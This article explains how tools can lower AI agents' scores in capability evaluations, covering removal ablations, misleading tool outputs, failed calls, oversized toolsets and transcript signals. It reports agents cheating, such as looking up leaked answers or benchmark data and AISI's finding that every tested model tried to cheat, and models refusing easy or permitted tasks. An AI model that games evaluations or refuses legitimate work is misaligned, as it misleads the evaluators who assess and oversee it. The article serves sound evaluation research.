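# Removing counterproductive tools from agent evaluations: how to detect that a tool hurts performance and test its removal

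## What it means for a tool to hurt an agent's performance

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, see the results and act again. The tools are software, such as a command-line shell, a web search or a file editor. The people testing the agent choose its tools, and they tend to provide many on the assumption that the model can ignore any it doesn't need.

Removing tools can improve an agent's performance. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-3 550B model resolved 65.8% of 500 real software issues when it had eight tools for reading, searching and editing files, fetching web pages and running shell commands. With only the shell tool, it resolved 69.4% of the same issues at less than half the cost.

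A tool is counterproductive if removing it raises a given model's expected score on a given set of tasks, with everything else the same. Governments and AI companies use agent scores to judge how dangerous a model might be, so a tool that lowers the score can lead them to underestimate the danger.

### One run, from prompt to score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published fragments of its agents' runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. In one, the agent had to find the word behind a SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that can't be directly reversed. The agent had three tools: bash (the shell), python, and a tool for submitting an answer.

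At the start of a run, the scaffold (the program around the model) combines the task instructions and the tool definitions into a prompt. A tool definition is text describing a tool's name, purpose and inputs. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the file editor's definition describes it as replacing an exact string in a file and lists its inputs: a path, the old text, the new text, and whether to replace every occurrence. This text is in the prompt even if the model never calls the tool. A tool is available when the model may call it, but it counts as used only when the model calls it.

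Next the model writes a response, and the scaffold looks in it for an action. GPT-4o proposed a brute-force search and wrote a Python script to hash strings of up to five lowercase letters until one matched. The scaffold ran the script, added the result to the record, and repeated the loop by prompting the model with the updated record. To keep the record within the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, METR's scaffold cut long tool outputs short and dropped steps from the middle of the record when the whole no longer fit.

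The model rereads a tool's output at every later step unless the scaffold trims it. *kw-bench* (2026), a comparison of four coding scaffolds, found that the tool output sent back to the model over the run totaled 277,000 characters in the leanest scaffold and 6.78 million in Anthropic's Claude Code, which was running a non-Anthropic model.

The hash run ended after that one script. GPT-4o called the submission tool with the word "fence", which METR describes as a random answer and classifies as "abruptly giving up". A grader then scores the submission. METR uses a number between 0 and 1, while many coding benchmarks give only a pass or a fail. The transcript is the full record of the run, including the instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

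Many writers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the agent harness (the scaffold) from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so a low score could come from either. It can even be hard to work out what the agent saw, because its inputs come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

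### The removal effect

To find out whether a tool is at fault, evaluators run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares results with and without it. For a tool *t* in a toolset *T*, the quantity they want is:

removal effect of *t* = E[score with *T* minus *t*] − E[score with *T*]

E stands for the expected value, the average over many repeats. An average is needed because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR ran each agent on each task ten times and averaged the results. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, does not fully solve this. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.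 If the removal effect is positive, the agent does better without the tool.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, once with a certain tool and once without it:

| | Passes without the tool | Fails without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the tool** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Fails with the tool** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The removal effect is 66 − 60, or 6 percentage points. It is also 16 − 10, because the 50 tasks that the agent passes both ways and the 24 that it fails both ways cancel out. The tool helps on ten tasks and hurts on sixteen. An agent that had the tool for the ten and lacked it for the sixteen would pass 76, which is well above what removal alone achieves. A tool that hurt six tasks and helped none would have the same removal effect of 6 points, and there would be no reason at all to keep it. (All this takes the counts at face value, and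 a split of 16 to 10 could easily be luck.)

The 6 points are not a property of the tool. They belong to one model on one set of tasks, with a certain budget and certain other tools to hand. Fan and colleagues made the same cut, down to the shell, for four models on two benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, which has the 500 software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks for the command line. Seven tools went at once, so these are removal effects for the group, in percentage points:

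| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | −15.0 | −10.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | −23.2 | +6.7 |

Without the tools, the smallest Nemotron model performs much worse and the largest performs better. Mistral does worse without them on SWE-Bench but better on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how much Mistral already used the shell. With every tool available, it sent 71.9% of its actions through the shell on Terminal-Bench, against 40.4% on SWE-Bench, so removing the other tools took away much less of what it relied on. The Terminal-Bench gains are uncertain, since neither was statistically significant and 6.7 points is only six of the 89 tasks. On SWE-Bench, Mistral's loss and Nemotron-3 550B's gain were both significant, so the evidence for a difference between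 models is stronger than the evidence for a difference between benchmarks.

Other experiments also suggest that the harm depends on the model. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that an unneeded tool cut one model's rate of correct answers from 99.4% to 23.4% but left another's at about 100%. In *kw-bench*, part of the problem was that companies design tools for their own models. Claude Code turns PDFs into page images, which suits Claude's vision, and OpenAI's Codex has patch and search tools in a format that the substitute model's setup could not call.

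The budget is the cap on how many tokens (chunks of text), steps or minutes an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising the cap alone changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent. The study was about compute, not tools, but it suggests that a wasteful tool could make an agent run out of budget before it finishes if the cap is tight, and might only add expense if the cap is loose.

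Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) observe in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate what a shell can do. Its Read tool, for example, does roughly what the shell command `cat` does. Removing Read therefore has little effect on an agent that keeps the shell, but an agent with no other way to open a file would be stuck. This overlap also means that the effects of removing tools individually can't be summed to predict the effect of removing them together. If two tools duplicate each other, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both can severely hurt performance.

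### Three complaints about a tool

People who call a tool bad for an agent may mean that it lowers the score, that it costs money without helping, or that it raises the score in a way the evaluator did not intend. Only a tool that lowers the score is counterproductive in the sense of having a positive removal effect, meaning that the score rises when the tool is removed.

Yang and colleagues give a good example of cost without benefit. They ran Claude Code and Codex on 93 computation tasks and 100 bug-fixing tasks, three times each, under three conditions. The agent had its default tools, a shell with some read-only browsing tools, or a single tool for executing code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points throughout, but costs varied much more. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the single tool saved 24.6% for Claude Code on the computation tasks and 19.9% for Codex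 on the bug fixes. However, this condition swapped tools rather than only removing them, and having fewer tools did not always save money. On the bug fixes, Codex cost 4.8% more with the shell and browsing tools than with its defaults.

Fan and colleagues tested a tool that lets the model retrieve old tool outputs after the scaffold has cleared them. In 32 matched comparisons, the agent did better with the tool in 15, worse in 14, and the same in three. In more than half of the settings where the tool was available, no model ever called it. Removing such a tool makes sense if the goal is a simpler or cheaper agent, but it will not reveal any hidden ability.

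A tool that raises the score by an unintended route has a negative removal effect, just as a useful tool does, so the change in score alone can't distinguish the two. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which cybersecurity agents found online blogs containing the secret strings that solve their challenges, and web-browsing agents went to the page that hosts the benchmark's own dataset. Fan and colleagues left web search out of their toolset because SWE-Bench tasks come from public GitHub issues, and a search could turn up the actual fix.

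In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those figures cover cheating by any means, so they don't measure how often a particular tool is to blame. Evaluators have to read the transcripts as well as the scores to tell a useful tool from a leak.

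### Why a score that is too low matters for safety

Elicitation is work on prompts, tools and scaffold meant to get the best performance a model is capable of. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes it as a way to unlock or enhance abilities that a model already has after training. AISI lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet as one technique, alongside better prompts, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. The purpose is to avoid underestimating what a model can do, and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would.

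Evaluators add tools to raise an agent's score. A counterproductive tool makes the model look less capable than it is, and this can't be detected from the final score alone. AISI's checklist for its researchers covers this risk in general terms, with guidance on fixing egregious failures and ensuring that agents use external tools appropriately.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why underestimating a model's capability is the worse error. A capability evaluation is supposed to produce an upper bound on how well the model will perform in some real deployment. In the 100-task example, an evaluator who never tried removing the tool would report 60, although the model can reach 66 without it. A company that had promised extra safeguards at 65 would then not apply them, even though an attacker could delete the tool.

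You can't tell from a score how much of an agent's ability its setup hides, but there are hints that setups hide a good deal. METR classified 152 failed GPT-4o runs and judged that 78 of them, about half, came from mistakes that general improvements in scaffolding or training could easily fix. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, though, and METR was not testing whether removing tools helped. A toolset can also be too small. Kirgis and colleagues cite published cases in which adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10%.

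Safety evaluators therefore have to choose tools carefully. The October 2025 study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gave its agent five tools, including Python, a shell, a disassembler and a decompiler (the last two turn compiled programs back into a readable form). Each could help one model and hinder another. But an evaluator who tries many toolsets and keeps the best one risks the opposite error. The International Network's guide warns that elicitation can also misjudge a model by overfitting, which means tuning the setup too closely to the tasks at hand.

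A tool that makes a test more realistic can also make its results harder to interpret. In the cyber tests involved in an incident disclosed by AISI in 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. That access also lets agents look up answers, but an evaluator who removes it for that reason loses part of what the test was meant to measure.

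## How a tool can lower an agent's score

A tool that the model calls can lower an agent's score by wasting the budget, returning false information, or failing and setting off a string of retries. An evaluator can inspect these calls in the transcript. A tool can also lower the score without being called, because its definition is in the prompt from the start, and in that case the transcript has no call to inspect.

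### Harm from availability alone

Paturi and colleagues measured this harm by asking models the same questions with and without a tool they didn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions, split evenly across ten domains with one tool each. In the weather domain, the tool looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as "What is the weather in Paris right now?" The other is on the same subject, but the tool can't answer it. An example is "Which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?", which a model should know from its training.

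Six models answered the questions under four conditions:

| Condition | Question | Tool available | Earlier tool call in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Needs the tool | Yes | No |
| C2 | Doesn't need the tool | No | No |
| C3 | Doesn't need the tool | Yes | No |
| C4 | Doesn't need the tool | Yes | Yes |

C2 shows whether the model knows the answer without the tool. C3 adds only the tool, so the difference between C2 and C3 is the effect of removing it. In C4, the model has just used the tool on the question that needs it. C1 tests whether the models can use the tool when they should. The prompt didn't tell them whether to use it.

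Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% in C2 to 63.5% in C3. Almost all of the loss came from four of them:

| Model | Correct, no tool (C2) | Correct, unneeded tool (C3) | Called the tool (C3) | Correct after an earlier call (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% |
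| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% |

Needless tool calls can't explain these losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 39 of its 500 trials in C3 but gave 383 wrong answers, so at least 344 of them came without a call. Grok made twice as many needless calls and answered correctly in every trial.

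Llama, by contrast, called the tool in most C3 trials, so the calls themselves may account for its losses. It seems to have trouble with tools in general. Even in C1, where it needed the tool and called it every time, it answered only 35.0% of questions correctly.

Flash-Lite's failures look more like refusals. Without a tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat the tool's scope as the limit of what they may answer. As evidence, they report that a short instruction saying tools are optional recovered most of the lost answers.

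They also argue that the worst losses came where the tool's job was closest to the question. With a tool for definite integrals available, the median model answered only 37% of the questions about indefinite integrals. The pattern isn't perfect, though. A unit converter is about as close as a tool can get to the question of how many metres are in a kilometre, yet the median for measurement questions was 91%. (The converter could arguably answer that question, which may be why.)

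An earlier tool call changed many answers without reliably fixing the problem. The models gave 2,945 correct answers in C2 and lost 1,056 of them in C3. In C4 they recovered 410 of the lost answers but lost 232 others that had stayed correct in C3. Some of this movement between C3 and C4 could be random, because each model answered each question only once per condition, but randomness could not explain a fall from 99.4% to 23.4% over 500 questions.

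The experiment has other limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the answers, is from the same family as three of the tested models, although a bias towards its own family would not explain why the Gemini models gave so many fewer correct answers when they had the tool. Four of the domains contain repeated questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a frontier model of late 2026. Each had one narrow tool and answered short factual questions. Paturi and colleagues didn't test coding agents, where the effect may be much smaller because a shell has no narrow scope that a model could mistake for a limit.

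In a transcript, this kind of harm shows up as the model refusing or giving up on an easy task, with no failed call or error message. The refusal may mention the tool's subject, as Flash-Lite's did, but a wrong answer with no explanation looks as if the model didn't know the answer. An evaluator can tell whether the tool caused the failure by running the same task without it. Checking only whether the model avoided the irrelevant tool would be misleading, because Flash-Lite would pass that check more than 92% of the time.

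### Searches that use up the budget

A standard example of a tool harming performance comes from *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 Turbo with different search tools on 300 software issues. One tool, modeled on the search function in text editors, showed one match at a time with some of the surrounding code, and the agent moved through the matches with "next" and "prev" commands. Another listed all the matches in a summary. In a third condition, the agent had no special search tool and had to use ordinary shell commands such as `grep`.

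| Search tool | Issues solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One match at a time | 36 | 12.0% |
| None | 47 | 15.7% |
| Summary of matches | 54 | 18.0% |

The removal effect was therefore +3.7 percentage points for the one-at-a-time tool and −2.3 for the summary tool. Both tools search the same code, so a bad result for one doesn't mean the agent is better off without search. The differences are only 11 and 7 issues and could be partly due to luck.

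The one-at-a-time tool hurt performance because the agent tended to call "next" until it had inspected every match, even when a search produced many. Each call used more money and context. Each issue had a budget of $4, and when a run went over it, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far. The summary tool avoided this by showing at most 50 results. If a query had more matches, the tool showed none of them and suggested a more specific query.

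The agent's score also depended on how much of a file the viewer showed at a time. The agent solved 18.0% of issues when the viewer showed 100 lines, 12.7% when it showed the whole file, and 14.3% when it showed 30 lines.

Models much newer than GPT-4 Turbo can also get stuck searching. *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to reproduce 300 diagrams in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in scientific papers. It scored each drawing from 0 to 100 by comparing its objects with those in the original. When the models could also search the TikZ documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 47.1 to 42.8, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 48.5 to 50.7.

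When Bo and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that Gemini kept making queries without a clear stopping point until it hit the token limit. Both models had the same tool, which suggests that their results differed because of how they used it. Gemini lost even more when editing diagrams. Its score fell by 8.5 points on the parts that should have stayed the same and by 3.5 points on the parts it had to change.

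A long run of searches can also have a cause outside the search tool, in which case removing the tool is the wrong fix. *SHarP* (2026), a study of removing parts of agents' scaffolds, describes a shopping agent that put the right products in its cart, then made 26 more searches and 26 requests for product details, changed nothing, and hit its step limit. The scaffold included instructions to look for cheaper alternatives. Without those instructions, the agent chose the same five products at the same price, checked for discounts and stopped.

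A tool may be hurting the agent if the transcript shows a series of calls whose results don't change what the agent does next. Such a run often ends at a limit, with a rushed answer or none. A high number of searches isn't enough evidence by itself, since a hard task may need many.

### Outputs that mislead the model

A tool can also work as designed and return something false. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models cope with deliberately altered tool outputs. The models answered factual questions with a web search, summarized documents with help from a sub-agent (a second language model), and did arithmetic with a tool that runs code. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the altered search results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

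The most relevant measure for tool removal is the override rate, which is how often a model gives the tool's false answer to questions it gets right without the tool. A model counted as getting a question right if at least two of its three attempts without the tool were correct. When the false outputs were plausible, the override rate averaged 56.4% for web search, 33.5% for the code tool and 26.8% for the sub-agent. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results.

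Stronger models do better but are still vulnerable. In a smaller web search test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. In the main test, when the search results contained an absurd answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models gave it as their own answer 12.6% of the time.

Models seem more likely to accept a calculation when it comes from a tool they called. In tests of six models, they adopted false results from the code tool 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in which tools were available and how the conversation ran, so the source of the number may not explain the whole difference. For web search, it made little difference whether the false information came from a tool or from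 the user.

These experiments show how much a false output can hurt, but a tool's effect on a real score also depends on how often its output is false. The same six models answered 94.2% of the factual questions correctly when the search results were right and about 53% without search. When the results were false, the models repeated the false answer 75.4% of the time. On these figures, the search tool would have to mislead the models on roughly half of the questions before removing it raised their score.

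Search adds almost nothing when a model can already answer the question, so even occasional false results lower the score. A search tool is therefore more likely to hurt performance on a benchmark of well-known facts than on one about recent events.

Misleading tool outputs do the most damage when nothing corrects them. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) kept an agent's prompt and available actions fixed and changed only what its tools returned. An agent that received misleading outputs throughout did worse than one that received no information from its tools. When accurate outputs followed early misleading ones, the agent partly recovered.

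An empty output can have a similar effect. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that gave an empty answer when its searches for obscure historical facts found nothing. Without the search tool, it might have answered correctly from memory. In another case, a search returned the wrong value for an identifier that the model knew, and a second agent used that value in a calculation.

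Even a correct output can cause trouble if the agent has to dig for the part it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared two ways of giving agents long reports from a simulator. The scaffold either pasted the report into the prompt, cut to a fixed length, or saved it to a file that the agent read through an outline. The agents computed the correct value about as often with the outline, but they gave it as their final answer less often. (The format in which a model must call tools can do harm of its own, according to *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026).)

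When a misleading output caused a wrong answer, the transcript may show the model stating the right answer before the tool contradicts it. Yang, Song and colleagues looked at cases where two Qwen models gave the code tool's false result, and found that the models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of them. In most of these cases, the reasoning also included the correct value. Models also tended to make more calls when the outputs were false, especially with the code tool.

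The final answer is a much poorer guide than the reasoning. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning. The reasoning can also be uninformative when the developer provides only summaries of it, as with two small GPT-5.4 models, whose summaries mentioned a conflict in less than 15% of such cases. An evaluator who finds no sign of doubt still has to compare the tool's output with the correct answer.

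### Failed calls and retries

Some tool calls fail. The model may call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a required input, or write a command that crashes. Each failed call uses one of the agent's steps, and the scaffold's error message takes up room in the record.

How often tool calls fail varies by model and by tool. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's tool calls returned an error, compared with 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Shell commands failed 11.0% of the time and file operations 0.3%. Lookups of US company filings, which require the agent to collect several identification numbers in stages, failed 5.2% of the time.

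One failed tool call can lead to more. In the SWE-agent experiments, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Repeated failed edits were the main problem in 23.4% of the unsolved issues, according to a language model used to categorize the failures. But a tool that fails often and visibly can still be well worth keeping. Removing the editing tool cut the share of solved issues from 18.0% to 10.3%. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use clumsy shell commands, which were also prone to errors.

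Retrying a failed tool call makes sense if the problem is temporary, such as a brief service outage. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agents that performed worse with more elaborate scaffolds, points out that a missing file will still be missing on the next attempt. Retrying then uses up the budget without giving the model new evidence. Calls that time out are especially wasteful and can leave the agent little time to write its final answer.

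Some fairly recent models often repeat failed calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted how often an agent called the same tool more than once with identical inputs. Gemini 3 Flash, planning one step at a time, did this in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. On one of the benchmarks, the step-by-step agent's rate rose to 66.9% when the search tool returned only its top result. The tool's quality and how the agent planned both contributed, so removing the tool is only one possible remedy.

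Evidence on whether failed calls cause failed tasks is mixed. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into agents' tools and found that failures to execute did more damage than the other tool faults it tried. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), most models succeeded less often when they made more tool errors, and the relationship was strongest for GPT-5. But this correlation doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, because a hard task tends to need more calls and produce more errors, even if the errors do no harm.

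*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on business software tasks, which the model did almost entirely by sending web requests from the shell. The model had similar error rates in the tasks it passed and the tasks it failed, and it usually recovered from errors.

Failed calls are the easiest kind of harm to find in a transcript because they leave error messages, but it is more useful to check how the agent responds to them. An agent that reads the error and changes its approach has lost a step or two. If it repeats the same call or spends the rest of the run repairing the damage, the tool may have caused the agent to fail the task.

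### Toolsets that are too large

A tool that is harmless alone can cause problems when an agent has many others. *Tool-space Interference*, a Microsoft Research talk by Easterbrook and Payne, describes cases in which adding an otherwise reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system perform worse. The problem has become more common with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP lets developers connect a model to ready-made collections of tools, called servers, so an agent can easily end up with hundreds of tools.

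Large toolsets take up space in the prompt. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any requests. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), 120 tools for managing cloud networks needed over 166,000 tokens with some models. Removing unused definitions can save money even if the agent does the same work. In one *SHarP* example, token costs fell by 32% after a file editor and two sets of guidance were removed, although the agent took the same number of steps.

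More tools also give the model more chances to choose badly, particularly when the tools resemble each other. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) built a set of 100 tools that includes several kinds that are easy to choose by mistake. Some are near-duplicates, such as one that searches emails and one that searches email IDs. Others are related to the task but do the wrong thing, such as a tool for creating a calendar event when the agent needs to update an existing one. The agent can also choose the right tool too early, such as trying to update an event before finding its ID.

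Older, smaller models lose accuracy fairly steadily as the number of tools grows. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right tool about 98% of the time from a list of 10 and about 88% from a list of 100.

The effect seems to be smaller for newer models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The models had either only the tools they needed or 128 tools, with the extra ones drawn from unrelated subjects. With ordinary tool calls, the extra tools lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Ten models did worse and four did better, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

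This result is only partly reassuring. Each condition had just 31 tasks, so one task changes the score by more than three percentage points, and the results for individual models mean little. The extra tools were also easy to rule out because they were unrelated to the task. The tools were dummies that returned their own inputs, so the experiment tested whether models wrote the right calls and could not show how a large toolset affects a long task.

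Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, used real tools and graded the outcome of 250 tasks, although their models are older. Each model had only the tools needed for the task, a set of more than 220, or the full collection of more than 550. The table gives success rates for a selection of the models, with a dash where a model couldn't take the full set in the normal way:

| Model | Needed tools only | 220+ tools | 550+ tools |
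|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 45.3% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7% | 18.9% | – |

Two of these models improved clearly with 220 tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed the same. Extra tools can help by giving the agent an alternative when its first attempt fails. In one task with the smaller set, Claude repeatedly gave the intended tool a wrong input and gave up when it had nothing else to try. With the larger set, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task.

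Both models in the table that could accept all 550 tools did much worse with them. The tool definitions took up about 140,000 tokens, which left Claude Sonnet 4 only about 60,000 of its 200,000-token window for the work. This makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from lack of space rather than bad tool choices.

GPT-5's success rate fell the most in the experiment, from 68.1% with the needed tools to 23.4% with more than 220. Most of that drop probably came from a change in how the model called tools, rather than from having more to choose among. The interface that Lei and colleagues used for GPT-5 accepted at most 128 tools, so they put the definitions in the system prompt and had the model write its calls as text. The same workaround cut Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 62.4% to 15.1% with the same tools. When changing the number of tools also changes how the model calls them,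 the score reflects both changes.

Other experiments suggest that stronger models cope better with large toolsets. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the tools sufficient for the task, while smaller models did better with fewer. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's performance held steady from 10 to 128 tools. However, *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tests agents on simulated personal apps, found that fewer tools improved performance, especially when the prompt was long. The number of tools alone is a poor predictor of harm. How similar the tools are and how much room they leave in the prompt probably matter more, though none of these experiments separates the two.

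When a large toolset causes a wrong choice, the transcript shows a plausible call to the wrong tool, a call to the right tool before the agent has the information it needs, or no call at all. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the share of responses in which the model failed to call any tool rose from 8.0% to 19.0% as the toolset grew. To catch these failures, an evaluator has to notice that a call is missing.

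## Signs of tool misuse in transcripts

An evaluation can produce far more text than anyone will read. When the UK AI Security Institute reviewed one set of its cybersecurity tests in 2025, it had 6,390 transcripts because nine models had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. Evaluators therefore start by using counts to choose which runs to read, and begin to suspect a particular tool only after reading them.

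In AISI's review, staff who read a sample of failed runs saw one model, anonymized as B4, refusing tasks. They then plotted the length of every transcript and found that about 30% of B4's runs were around 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 called this tool, which could only check a proposed answer, 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

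The transcripts show that B4 was refusing the work and typing its refusals into the submission tool. An evaluator who saw only the call counts might have blamed the tool, but removing it would not have solved the problem and would have left the agent with no way to answer.

### Seven signs and their definitions

An evaluator can compute most of these signs for each tool from the logs. All of them can have innocent explanations.

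| Sign | Definition | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | Calls to the tool per run, or its share of all tool calls | The task needs the tool |
| Error rate | Failed calls to the tool divided by all calls to it | The agent is reproducing a bug on purpose |
| Repeated identical calls | Calls with the same tool and inputs as the call before | The agent is checking on a slow process |
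| Output never referred to again | Share of the tool's outputs that no later message, call or answer draws on | An empty search ruled something out |
| Share of budget | Tokens spent on the tool's definition, calls and outputs, divided by all tokens in the run | The output contains the material the task is about |
| Calls to tools that don't exist | Calls that name a tool outside the toolset | The agent slipped once and corrected itself |
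| Runs ended early | Failed runs that hit a limit, or that the agent abandoned with budget left | The task is beyond the model |

A low rate of tool calls can also be a sign of misuse. AISI measured the share of each model's messages that contained a tool call, which should have been close to 100% in its scaffold but was below 75% for three models. Whenever a message had no call, the scaffold told the model to continue, and these prompts used up tokens and cluttered the transcript.

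Error rates are hard to interpret because some failures are a normal part of the work. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus on 30 bug-fixing tasks. Runs with at least one failed call averaged 8.7 failed calls for DeepSeek and 7.3 for Qwen, yet the models fixed 21 and 19 of the 30 bugs. In one run, the agent found that a testing package was missing and later installed it. When the researchers added automatic reminders to reconsider after an error, the agent first tried to write alternative code and installed the package only after more failures.

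Error counts can distinguish runs of similar length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two models using the SWE-agent scaffold on a task that needed a one-line fix. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made one edit and solved it. GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Since Claude edited cleanly in the same scaffold, the problem was probably how GPT-4 used the editor rather than the editor itself.

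The number of repeated calls depends heavily on the definition. Yang, Liu and Sun first counted any two consecutive calls with the same tool and inputs as a repeat. DeepSeek did this three times in the 30 tasks and moved on by itself each time, and Qwen never did it. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to three calls in a row. They also looked for loops, in which the agent repeats a whole sequence of actions. A detector that compared only tool names found three loops in DeepSeek's runs, while one that also compared inputs, output lengths, errors and other features found 36. The researchers checked the second detector's eight alerts in a single run by hand and judged six justified.

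Retrying a tool after an error is, by itself, a poor sign that a run will fail. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) sorted failed runs by how many calls followed the first error and whether the final answer was valid. In 48.6% of the failures, the agent kept using tools intensively without recovering. In 26.7%, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. In the rest, it used too few tools, or used them but failed to put together a correct answer. Models with similar accuracy could fail in different ways, so the same tool might need a different remedy for each model.

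An evaluator who measures a tool's share of the token budget should count rereading. Unless the scaffold trims the record, the agent rereads a tool's output at every later step, so an output of *L* tokens that arrives at step *s* of a run with *T* steps adds about *L* × (*T* − *s*) tokens of reading. A single call that opens a 5,000-token file at step 10 of 60 therefore adds about 250,000 tokens, a tenth of the 2.5 million that AISI allowed per attempt. The same call at step 55 adds about 25,000.

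It is harder to tell whether the agent used a tool's output. A program can search later messages for distinctive names and numbers from the output, but this misses paraphrases and decisions based on an empty result, so a person or a language model usually has to judge each call.

A call to a tool that doesn't exist suggests that the model has misread the tool definitions or is used to a different scaffold. A "command not found" error from a shell looks similar, but it means that the shell tool works and a program is missing from the computer. That points towards installing the program rather than removing the shell.

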